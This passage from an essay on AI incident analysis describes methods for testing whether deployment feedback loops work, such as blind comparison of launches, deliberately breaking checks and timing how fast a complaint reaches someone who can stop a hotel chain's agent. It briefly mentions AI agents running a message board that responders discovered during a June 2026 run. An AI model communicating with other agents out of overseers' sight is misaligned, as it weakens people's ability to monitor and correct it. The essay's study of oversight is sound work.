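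The remedy is to study cases without a loss too. A developer could collect the records of 40 launches, some of which went badly, and cut each record off at approval. Analysts who did not know the outcomes would then check each launch for the four faults. If the bad launches had no more faults than the good ones, poor feedback would be common but would not explain the failures. The Microsoft study makes a comparison, but only between AI incidents and other incidents. It found that AI services relied more on people to notice trouble, but it did not show that this made trouble more likely.

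Companies can also measure a feedback loop before anything goes wrong. Wu deliberately breaks parts of the assistant to see whether the checks respond, and found the 67 empty checks this way. The hotel chain could similarly submit a realistic complaint about a cancelled room and time how long it takes to reach someone who can switch off the agent. If the chain had said beforehand that this should take an hour, a result of nine days would show a problem without relying on hindsight.

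Finally, if the right person received an accurate warning in time and went ahead anyway, an analyst should conclude that the feedback was adequate and that the person's incentives, authority or judgment explain the decision. Two of the nine incidents come close to this. OpenAI's approvers had heard the testers' doubts before they launched the April 2025 update, and its responders had found the agents' message board before on-call staff advised that the June 2026 run could continue. An analyst who blamed feedback in both cases might recommend sending another alert to people who had already been warned.
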